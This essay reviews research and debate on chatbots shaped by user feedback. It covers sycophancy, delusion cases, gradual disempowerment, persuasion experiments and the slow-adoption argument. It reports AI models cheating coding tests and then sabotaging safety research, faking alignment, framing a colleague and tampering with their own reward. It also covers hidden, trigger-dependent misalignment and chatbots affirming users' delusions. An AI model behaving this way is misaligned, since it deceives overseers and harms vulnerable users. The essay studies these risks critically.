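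For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students talk to a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 messages per student. They then gave five models advice questions from the same Reddit forum, with and without the students' conversations or a short profile drawn from them. Adding a profile increased agreement with the person asking by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

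Llama became 25 per cent more agreeable when given the students' full conversations, and 15 per cent more agreeable when given artificial conversations unrelated to the students. Some of the effect may therefore come from long conversations in general rather than from knowledge of the user. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

These effects grow as each person uses a chatbot more. A chatbot could become more sycophantic over several years as the company accumulates records of its users, even if the number of users stays the same and the company never trains on their feedback.

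### Cases of delusion and self-harm

The most serious reports are about individual users. Jain and colleagues cite press accounts of a man who, over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. In another case, ChatGPT reportedly told a psychiatric patient that he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed it strongly enough. Cheng and colleagues also cite cases of self-harm and suicide linked to sycophantic chatbots.

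Press investigations and lawsuits are like medical case reports, which describe single patients to alert other doctors to a possible danger. They can show that a harm occurs, how severe it can be and how it developed. Full chat logs are especially useful because they can show whether the person or the chatbot first introduced an idea. But journalists choose striking cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers choose evidence that supports the claim, so neither source can establish how often such harm occurs.

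With so many users, some tragedies would follow heavy chatbot use by coincidence. Suppose one person in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year. If a chatbot had 800 million users and no effect on anyone's mental health, 160,000 of them would still have a first episode each year, and some would have talked to it about their delusions. If the chatbot raised the risk by a tenth, it would cause another 16,000 episodes a year. Nobody could pick out those 16,000 by reading individual stories.

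It is easier to change a chatbot's replies than to show that they caused harm. Lee reports an experiment by Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech, who ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusions. Replies that affirmed a delusion fell by 73.8 per cent when the models were instructed not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user, and by 77 per cent when the models also checked their own answers. No real patients took part, so the experiment can't show that the instruction would prevent harm.

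Even when a chatbot plainly encourages a delusion, it is impossible to tell from the log alone where the behaviour came from. The source could be pre-training text, annotators' preferences, users' ratings, a careless instruction or the memory of earlier conversations. To isolate the effect of users' ratings, a company could run an A/B test of two versions of the same model, one trained with the ratings and one without, and count the severe conversations. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, by the usual rule for A/B tests, detecting a 10 per cent increase would take about 2 million conversations with each version. A company with 100 million conversations a day could collect enough for both versions in about an hour.

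## Whether feedback-driven misalignment could become catastrophic

The harms described so far happen to one person at a time. Across hundreds of millions of users, they could add up to a public health disaster, such as the 16,000 extra psychotic episodes a year in the invented example above. But governments, courts and companies would still function and could respond. A catastrophe here means mass death or a lasting loss of human control over those institutions, and a flattering chatbot doesn't cause either merely by reaching more people.

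Feedback-driven misalignment would become catastrophic only if something else happened as well. Institutions might come to depend on systems that are good at winning approval but bad at the tasks they are used for. A model that had learned to game feedback might go on to worse misconduct, or a single model might influence a large part of the population in the same direction. Each route involves several steps, all of which must happen, so its likelihood depends most on the least certain step.

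### Slow erosion of human control

1. Institutions give more of their work to AI systems, and judge the systems by measures of approval such as satisfaction ratings or the number of complaints.
2. The systems become better at raising the measure than at doing the job behind it.
3. People notice some failures and correct the measures. But as the work gets harder to follow, they need other AI systems, judged in the same way, to tell them what is going wrong.
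4. Institutions that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't, and people lose the money and bargaining power with which they could have forced a change.
5. Nobody can reverse the arrangement.

Much of this argument comes from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human preferences. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a system can try many messages and keep the ones that work. To help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, trial and error is little use, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between the two kinds of goal. Christiano expects the measures that institutions rely on to fail in ways like these:

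| Who relies on the measure | What they measure | How a system could raise it without doing the job |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Profit | Manipulate customers and capture regulators |
| Investors | Their own sense of having an effect on the world | Persuade them that they have had one |
| Police | Complaints and reported feelings of safety | Suppress complaints and hide failures |
| Legislators | Whether a law seems to solve a problem | Make the problem harder to see |

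Suppose a police force has a chatbot handle burglary reports, and judges it by callers' ratings and the number of open cases. The chatbot can improve both figures by helping detectives catch burglars or, more easily, by persuading callers that the police have already done all they could. The chief of police might ask another system to audit the chatbot, but if she keeps whichever auditor she finds most convincing, the auditor is also under pressure to persuade people.

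In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people could lose the power to object even if no AI system seeks power. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on their work. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would the consumer spending that guides what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might remain rich but direct a dwindling share of the economy or, in a harsher version, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

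User feedback contributes to only part of this. A model trained entirely on accounting problems, with no user feedback, could still replace accountants. Feedback matters more in steps 2 and 3, where approval hides failures that people would otherwise correct. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that if teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone, important work could drift away from human values even while humans still do some of it.

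The last step is the least certain, because people usually fight back when institutions stop serving them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh, for describing only feedback that makes matters worse and showing a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people interpret a new technology, organize for or against it, and change its course. The flattering GPT-4o update is a small example of this, since users complained within two days and OpenAI withdrew it.

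Christiano expects resistance, but he thinks most of it would be misdirected, because people would sense that something was wrong without being able to say what. He also expects that a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he added that once people had delegated their work to about 100 billion AI workers, almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI workers, would oppose undoing the delegation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of the profits on changing laws and public opinion.

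These replies concern a world with far more delegation than today's, and nobody has evidence from such a world. Jedlička doesn't claim that such a world would be safe. He expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, and thinks this conflict could be the most disruptive part. He also expects people's attachment to AI to help shape events. In August 2025, users made OpenAI restore GPT-4o, which showed how a product tuned to please people can gain defenders. They delayed its retirement by about six months but did not prevent it.

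### From gaming feedback to wider misconduct

1. A model learns to get high scores by means its developers did not intend.
2. The habit spreads, and the model misbehaves in ways that training never rewarded.
3. The misconduct survives further training and doesn't show up in tests.
4. A company or government gives the model control over something important.
5. The model causes damage, or disables the people overseeing it, before anyone can stop it.

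In 2024, Denison and colleagues studied whether flattery might lead to worse behaviour. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), they described sycophancy as specification gaming, which is unintended behaviour that training happens to reward. They trained models on a series of easily gamed tasks, beginning with flattery about politics. Very rarely, a model trained on the whole series rewrote the code that calculated its own reward.

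Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that the spread could be much broader. They fine-tuned a model on examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic produced it with reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat the tests in their coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

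*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, because outsiders could not inspect Anthropic's models or training tasks. In the first version of the experiment, the prompt described the possible cheats and told the models not to use them, but nearly all the models learned to cheat anyway. In the most misaligned of these runs, the models misbehaved in 4.0 to 6.4 per cent of cases on average across the tests. In one test, the model was an assistant at a trading firm and could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules, which it did in 4 to 27 per cent of cases in those runs.

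In a second version, the models learned about the cheats from invented documents instead of the prompt. The four runs that learned to cheat had average misconduct rates of 5.7 to 12.8 per cent, and one framed the colleague in 65 per cent of cases. But the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed little increase in misconduct in the first version and never learned to cheat in the second. Some of the smallest model's misconduct also appeared in a comparison run where cheating was impossible. Golechha and colleagues conclude that these models reliably learn to cheat but only sometimes become misaligned more widely.

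Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a stronger effect in Llama-3.3-70B, another open model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would usually fail. By the end of training, the runs that learned to cheat did so almost every time, and their misalignment scores had clearly risen. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model cheated just as readily, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. What seems to spread is less the cheating itself than its association with wrongdoing. (Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such prompts, so this remedy may not work for every model.)

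Jose and Stastny also tried to break the association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to endorse this view, even in debates, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than the models without this training. So a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how later training will change it.

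In real training, bad examples are mixed with many good ones, which can hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the examples were insecure code. Misaligned answers to ordinary questions stayed below 0.4 per cent, but rose to 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for the answer to be formatted as code. Further training on 10,000 examples of good conversation did not fully remove the effect. Williams and colleagues' chatbots were similar in that they passed standard tests but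 misbehaved with particular users.

None of these studies used feedback from real users:

| Study | What the model learned from | Misconduct beyond the trained task |
|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues | Scores on gameable tasks, beginning with flattery | Tampering with its own reward, very rarely |
| Betley and colleagues | Examples of insecure code | Harmful and deceptive answers on unrelated subjects |
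| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Coding tests that it could cheat | Sabotage and deception |
| Golechha and colleagues | Coding tests that it could cheat | In some models, at widely varying rates |
| Jose and Stastny | Incorrect coding tests | Yes, unless the prompt permitted cheating |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Bad examples mixed with good ones | Yes, when a prompt resembled the bad examples |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' approval | Little sign of it on standard tests |
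| El and Zou | A simulated audience's choices | Not tested |

Step 2 is therefore the weak point, at least when the problem comes from users' approval. Learning to flatter probably leads to less misconduct of other kinds than learning to cheat does. Cheating on a test is plainly against the rules, while decent people often flatter, so a model may associate flattery less with wrongdoing. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot justified even its worst advice as kindness. But their booking chatbot's false confirmations are hard to distinguish from other lies. Researchers could fairly cheaply train such chatbots again and test whether they would frame a colleague.

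More users would do little to speed up the best-documented version of this route, because the number of users doesn't affect how easy it is to cheat on a coding test.

### One adviser for many people

1. A large share of the population takes advice from one model, or from a few similar ones.
2. The advice leans in one direction, because of an error or because training rewarded it.
3. People follow the advice and gradually stop checking it.
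4. Their combined choices give power to the wrong people or weaken the institutions that could limit the damage.
5. The effects last after the error comes to light.

Ordinary advice is safer than this because different advisers make different mistakes. Suppose advisers' biases on some question vary with a standard deviation of σ, and N advisers each serve an equal share of the public. If any two biases have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the public's average bias is

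σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If σ is 5 points on some scale of opinion, the average error is typically 5 points with a single adviser and 0.05 points with 10,000 unrelated advisers. Four unrelated chatbots would reduce it to 2.5 points. But if the chatbots had learned from similar data and their biases had a correlation of 0.5, the error would be about 4 points, so having several companies to choose from would help only a little.

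Researchers have now measured fairly well how far a chatbot could move people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and persuaded people to give more to charity.

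The models' advantage seems to come from the amount they can write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Persuasion depended more closely on the number of claims than on the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims.

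Among participants whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change a country's course, but people talk to chatbots repeatedly. If the effect faded at a constant rate over ten months, it would lose about 17 per cent each month. At that rate, a monthly conversation that added only 2 points would eventually maintain a shift of around 10. Real shifts in opinion probably don't fade or accumulate so regularly, and Hackenburg and colleagues studied paid participants who had agreed to talk about politics.

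Reliance can also grow over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains control as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose that in her first month using a chatbot, a woman acts on a tenth of its financial advice without checking it, and a year later she does so with nine tenths. The same rate of bad advice now does up to nine times as much damage. A pre-release test showing that no single answer could do much harm would miss this change because the chatbot's answers help cause it.

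All of this evidence concerns models' ability to persuade. The researchers told their models to persuade people and which side to take, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to do so by itself. El and Zou came slightly closer to testing this with their simulated audience. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to those from before training in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. But the task had already specified what the model should sell.

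Optimizing for users' approval is unlikely to push them all in the same direction. A chatbot trained to get good ratings from a socialist and a conservative does best by agreeing with each of them, as Williams and colleagues' political chatbot did. This may entrench their views, but it doesn't move them the same way. A push in one direction would have to come from something else, such as an error in the training data or an instruction from the company's owner. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Companies could do this without using any user feedback.

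The exception is a change that would make almost any user easier to please. If people who trusted newspapers and friends less also rated their chatbot higher or returned to it more often, the influence incentive would push socialists and conservatives alike towards relying on it. That would weaken some of the checks that catch errors in step 3. This is still theoretical, since no experiment has found a deployed chatbot learning to lower users' trust in other sources.

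### Do short-term ratings produce long-term aims?

If a company trains a chatbot only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single replies, the training doesn't reward plans to gain influence later. The worst result should therefore be a chatbot that flatters people but pursues nothing beyond the next reply.

This objection is largely right about ratings of single replies. Christiano worries that a model seeking influence would also get high scores, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. But if such a model and a simple flatterer earned equal scores, the ratings would not favour the dangerous one, though they would not remove it either. Christiano says he doesn't know how often influence-seeking models would arise. He is somewhat reassured that training changes models gradually, since a model may learn roughly the right behaviour before it is capable of such a strategy.

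The objection is weaker when a company also chooses between versions of a model by how many users return weeks later. Training on long tasks, such as running a business for months, could also reward a model for gathering money and influence, though that reward would come from business results rather than users' ratings. Slow erosion doesn't require a model with long-term aims, because it continues as long as institutions keep choosing such systems.

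### Checkable tasks and the developer's responsibility

Companies now do much of their training on mathematics and coding problems that a program can check. This makes a model's behaviour depend less on approval, because flattery doesn't make a proof valid. But users' ratings could still shape more than a chatbot's tone, because no program can check advice about a marriage or a career. Models can also cheat on checkable tasks, as the coding experiments above show.

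Training on checkable tasks does not necessarily reduce sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. One of them, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 81.8 per cent of the time before its final stage, which used checkable rewards, and 93.5 per cent of the time afterwards. In another, Tülu 3, the rate rose only from 92.0 to 93.5 per cent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the greater sycophancy of larger models to their skill at inferring what a user believes. Training that improves a model's reasoning might make it more sycophantic in the same way, though these increases could have other causes.

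Yang and colleagues' main finding supports a different objection, that the fault lies with developers rather than with users' preferences. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: giving in when a user disputes a correct answer, agreeing with opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. Models fine-tuned only on example answers already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Because developers choose the example answers and profit from the engagement that sycophancy brings, Yang and colleagues hold them more responsible than the people who supply the preferences.

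This is good evidence that removing user ratings would not be enough to make chatbots honest. It is weaker evidence of what heavy training on ratings can do, because the three models learned from public datasets, not from the live reactions of a product's users. The mixed results also fit Shapira and colleagues' theory that preference training can make a model either more or less sycophantic. User feedback can also enter before preference training begins, as it did with Meta's AI characters.

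A broader version of the objection is that an engagement-seeking chatbot does exactly what its company wants, so the problem is corporate motives and the remedy is regulation. This is sometimes true, but OpenAI did not intend the flattery of the GPT-4o update, and better motives would not have helped it predict what its combination of rewards would produce. A company's motives matter even less for the erosion route, because competition can push well-meaning and badly behaved companies towards the same systems.

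### Does business punish harm?

A company whose chatbot hurts people can expect bad publicity, lawsuits and lost customers. This pressure probably explains why the most absurd flattery lasted only days.

It works best on harm that users notice and dislike. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments felt they had learned as much from false claims as from accurate ones, so they would have had little reason to complain. El and Zou add that deception and disinformation usually harm the public rather than the company, unless a court finds the company liable.

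Correcting visible failures could even make a larger one harder to anticipate. Christiano suggests that if companies promptly fix every small failure, there may never be a medium-sized one that alarms governments into acting. This is speculative and a bad reason to leave small failures uncorrected, but it means that a long run of successful repairs is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### Conditions for a catastrophe

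For feedback-driven misalignment to become catastrophic, four conditions would probably have to hold at the same time:

| Condition | What it means | Is it met today? |
|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | Training or selection rewards effects that appear weeks or years later | Partly. Companies count returning users over days or weeks, but much feedback concerns single replies |
| Authority over important systems | AI controls money, infrastructure or force, or people in charge follow its advice without checking | To a limited extent. People still make most important decisions, though some rely heavily on AI advice |
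| Correlated behaviour | Many copies fail in the same way at once | Largely. One update changed GPT-4o for all its users within two days |
| Blocked correction | People cannot change, replace or switch off the systems | No. OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in about a day |

These conditions are not independent, because relying on a system gives it more authority and makes it harder to remove. If each had a 30 per cent chance of being met regardless of the others, the probability of all four holding would be just under 1 per cent. If the first had a 30 per cent chance and each of the others became 70 per cent likely once the earlier ones held, the probability would be about 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. They show only that the overall probability depends heavily on how the conditions are connected.

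Blocked correction is the condition furthest from being met, and it separates a lasting catastrophe from a severe but temporary one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines living people as permanently disempowered when they have lost both real influence and any realistic way to restore it. Officials could keep their formal authority throughout. In one of Christiano's examples, military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

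The ability to correct a system can disappear well before anyone needs it. A hospital can switch off a faulty system the same day if it has kept enough doctors to run its wards without it. If it dismissed those doctors years ago, it still has the legal right to switch the system off, but patients may die as a result.

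## What slow adoption changes

A hospital that hands its wards over to AI in two years has fewer chances to notice mistakes than one that takes twenty. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue why they expect most institutions to adopt AI slowly. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades.

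Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new working habits, organizations and laws. A breakthrough in invention does not speed up the other steps by much. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise productivity, because factories gained from it only after their owners redesigned them around production lines.

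Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in internal tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help to a doctor who has not yet spotted the infection. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution wherever AI could do serious damage.

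They therefore think people will have time to find and correct misaligned systems. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more important work. They call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative of the risks that we discuss", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is.

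The paperclip robot's theft makes it look bad, so it is a poor model of a system trained on user feedback, such as a chatbot that looks good when it flatters people. The flattering GPT-4o update did better than its rivals in the A/B test that should have caught the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor single out reinforcement learning towards a single goal over a long period as notorious for misalignment, but they expect such systems to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. Engagement-ranked feeds, close relatives of this design, have been very effective by their owners' metrics.

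Besides early tests, they propose continuous monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limits on what each system can access. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they concede that some harms of sycophancy, including what the press calls AI psychosis, surprised most observers. They write that they had expected chatbots to cause mental health problems of some kind, but that predicting which ones is much harder. In their view, slow adoption is valuable because it gives people time to respond to harms nobody foresaw.

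### Harm before and during a repair

Suppose a new chatbot has a fault that harms 0.07 per cent of the people who start using it, and the company notices after 100 cases. (The rate is OpenAI's figure for weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, used here only as an example of something rare.) The company will notice when it has had about 100 / 0.0007 = 143,000 users. By then the fault will have harmed 100 people, whether it took three months or three years to reach that many users.

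Now suppose the repair takes six months and new users keep arriving. If the user base doubles every 3 months, it reaches about 571,000 by the time the repair is finished, and the fault has harmed 400 people. If it doubles every 12 months, it reaches about 202,000, and the fault has harmed 141. Slow adoption therefore reduces the number of people harmed by 259. The whole reduction comes during the repair, because the fault harms the same number of people before detection at either growth rate.

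In general,

people harmed = k × 2^(R / D)

where k is the number of cases it takes to notice the fault, R is the time the repair takes and D is the time in which the user base doubles. The share of users who are vulnerable doesn't appear. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking. If a fault harmed 5 per cent of users, the company would notice it after 2,000 users instead of 143,000, but the total harmed would again be 400 or 141. A rarer fault just takes more users to find. The totals are also much the same if users face the risk every month instead of once, because a steadily doubling user base produces a steadily doubling number of cases.

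Other assumptions change the totals a great deal:

| When the company notices | Time to repair | Harmed if users double every 3 months | Harmed if users double every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 cases | 1 month | 126 | 106 |
| After 100 cases | 6 months | 400 | 141 |
| After 100 cases | 2 years | 25,600 | 400 |
| 12 months after a launch to 100,000 users | 6 months | 4,480 | 198 |

When a company can repair a fault within weeks, the pace of adoption hardly matters. When the repair takes years, it matters enormously.

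The last row of the table replaces the count of cases with a fixed delay, because some harms take time to show however many people they affect. The man who put his savings into a café, for example, discovers the harm about a year later. In this case slow adoption does reduce harm before detection, because a fast-growing company adds more users to the faulty product during the delay. In the example, the fast-growing company has 6.4 million users by the end of the repair, compared with about 283,000 for the slow-growing one, and it has harmed more than twenty times as many people.

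Real faults fall between these two assumptions. Users spotted the flattery of April 2025 almost at once. With delusions, the delay depended on when OpenAI decided to look for them, so more cases did little to alert the company. Its leaders received the first strange emails about five months before the release of GPT-5, so six months is a reasonable guess for the delay with this kind of fault.

In the model, the fault is also present from the start, but a chatbot trained on user feedback can acquire one later. It may learn to recognize a rare group of users only after enough of them have rated its replies. Slow adoption would then delay the fault until the chatbot had behaved well for years with fewer users, and by then people might have stopped checking what it told them. A good record with the first 100,000 users is therefore weaker evidence of future good behavior than it would be for a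 product that stayed the same.

### Updates to products people already use

Slow adoption can protect only people who have not yet started using the product. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If OpenAI introduced the fault in an update for all of them, 0.07 per cent would be 840,000 people. The company would have its first 100 cases almost immediately, and slower sign-ups would not protect the rest.

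Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem. People adopted the internet gradually in the 1990s because computers were expensive, connections were slow and there was little to see, so they learned what to trust as they went along. AI companies can now deliver a new capability to everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", since people may not use what they have access to. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day.

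This is a good argument about features that people have to choose and learn to use, but it doesn't apply to a change in how the default model talks. Nobody had to adopt the flattery in GPT-4o, because it appeared in conversations people were already having.

A company can recreate slow adoption by releasing each update in stages. To keep the first stage to 143,000 people, OpenAI would have to begin with about 0.012 per cent of its weekly users. Even a release to 1 per cent would reach 12 million people, and the fault would harm 8,400 of them. But a staged release helps only if the company is looking for the fault, and OpenAI was not looking for flattery when it tested the flattering update.

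### Personal and institutional use

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and has since grown twelvefold, doubling roughly every nine or ten months. Firms have adopted AI more slowly. The share of American firms using it, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate the share would double in a little over two years. If it instead kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take more than four years to reach half of all firms.

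Both measures are crude. A firm that uses AI to draft advertisements counts the same as one that lets it approve loans, and weekly users may spend very little time with a chatbot. *AI as Normal Technology* cites an August 2024 study which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote it, have also objected that early counts of ChatGPT's users mostly reflected curiosity, because it reached 100 million users in two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. That was fair about 2023, but curiosity can't explain 1.2 billion weekly users nearly four years after the launch.

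Personal and institutional use of AI create different risks. Feedback comes from personal use. A woman who asks ChatGPT about her marriage can press thumbs up whether or not her employer has an AI strategy, so the slow reorganization of firms doesn't limit how many ratings an AI company collects or how many people its models might flatter. The gradual loss of human control depends on institutions giving AI systems real authority, which they appear to be doing much more slowly than people are taking up AI for personal use.

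The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes even this. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly surpasses people. The group argues that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest adopters, not the most careful, and that staff can bring AI into an institution without waiting for approval. Doctors may already be using a chatbot to plan treatment while their hospital is still deciding whether to adopt a sepsis tool. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

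Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical evidence very differently. Their guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but largely for mundane tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two surveys almost certainly measure different things, and neither shows how often doctors change a decision because of a chatbot's answer. A doctor who asks for a second opinion can also still diagnose without one, at least at first.

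Unofficial use is still a gap in the normal-technology argument. The argument relies on protections such as audits, liability and regulation, which work best when an institution knows which systems it depends on. If half of a ministry's staff privately consult the same chatbot, the ministry has never tested it, can't tell when an update changes its advice and has no plan for doing without it. This dependence could grow for years without appearing in any survey of firms.

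### What a slow pace cannot prevent

The two camps have since set out what they agree on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote with three of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario. They all expect AI to spread gradually through the economy until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best people, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect, and that current systems should not control critical infrastructure or government decisions on their own.

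This last agreement is hard to reconcile with the paperclip robot. If evaluations often miss misalignment, a system can pass its early tests and still be unsafe for more important work. The original argument now supports only control, which means limiting what any system can do in case it turns out to be misaligned. Slow adoption helps with control because institutions can set the limits before they depend on the system.

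They still disagree about what happens later. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that the impacts may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project adds that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without redesigning a factory or persuading a regulator. If that research accelerated sharply, the average firm's adoption rate would be a poor guide to how much time remained.

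Slow adoption also doesn't protect against some risks that exist now. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI would affect jobs gradually, but he was not reassured about its dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that they never meant slow diffusion to protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organization to change. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on investment in defences. Slow adoption also wouldn't have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the attack came from OpenAI agents under test and not from a product with users. These are capability-threshold risks. In *The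 AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call for more research on controlling agents and for changes in how AI companies govern themselves.

### Whether anyone uses the time

Extra years prevent harm only if people use them. Social media is the obvious precedent, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves present it as a case where market forces failed and regulators were slow. They give two reasons, both based on a comparison with transport. The first is that investigators can usually work out whether a vehicle failed in a crash, but it is very hard to show that a feed caused someone's depression or a country's divisions. The second is that transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the early decades of the car, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's job.

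Slower early growth in the use of social media feeds would not obviously have brought rules sooner. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, and the first American trials over claims that social media companies had made their products addictive by design took place almost twenty years later, in 2026. The European Commission opened a case against TikTok in February 2024, partly over addictive design, and took two years to issue preliminary findings. Most of the people concerned had been using feeds for a decade or more when the trials began, so the speed at which feeds spread was not the main reason for the delay.

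Lawmakers have responded to chatbots sooner. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, and it took effect the following January. It requires companies to disclose that a companion is not human where people might be misled, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier draft would also have restricted techniques that encourage excessive use, such as unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed that restriction. The law therefore addresses some of the worst results of engagement, but it doesn't stop companies from training on users' ratings or choosing the model that brings the most people back.

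The federal government has made less progress. Kapoor and Narayanan observed in May 2026 that it had not yet taken concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame decades of accumulated procedure and veto points. This is an important admission because their whole approach depends on ordinary policymaking. Slow adoption loses much of its value if governments can't use the time it provides.

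Responsibility is easier to assign for chatbots than for feeds, because a chat log records exactly what the system told a particular person. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it faced five wrongful-death suits. It had also begun searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, encouraging users to take breaks, and offering alerts to parents. A log doesn't prove that the chatbot caused a death, but it gives a court far more evidence than a list of videos someone watched.

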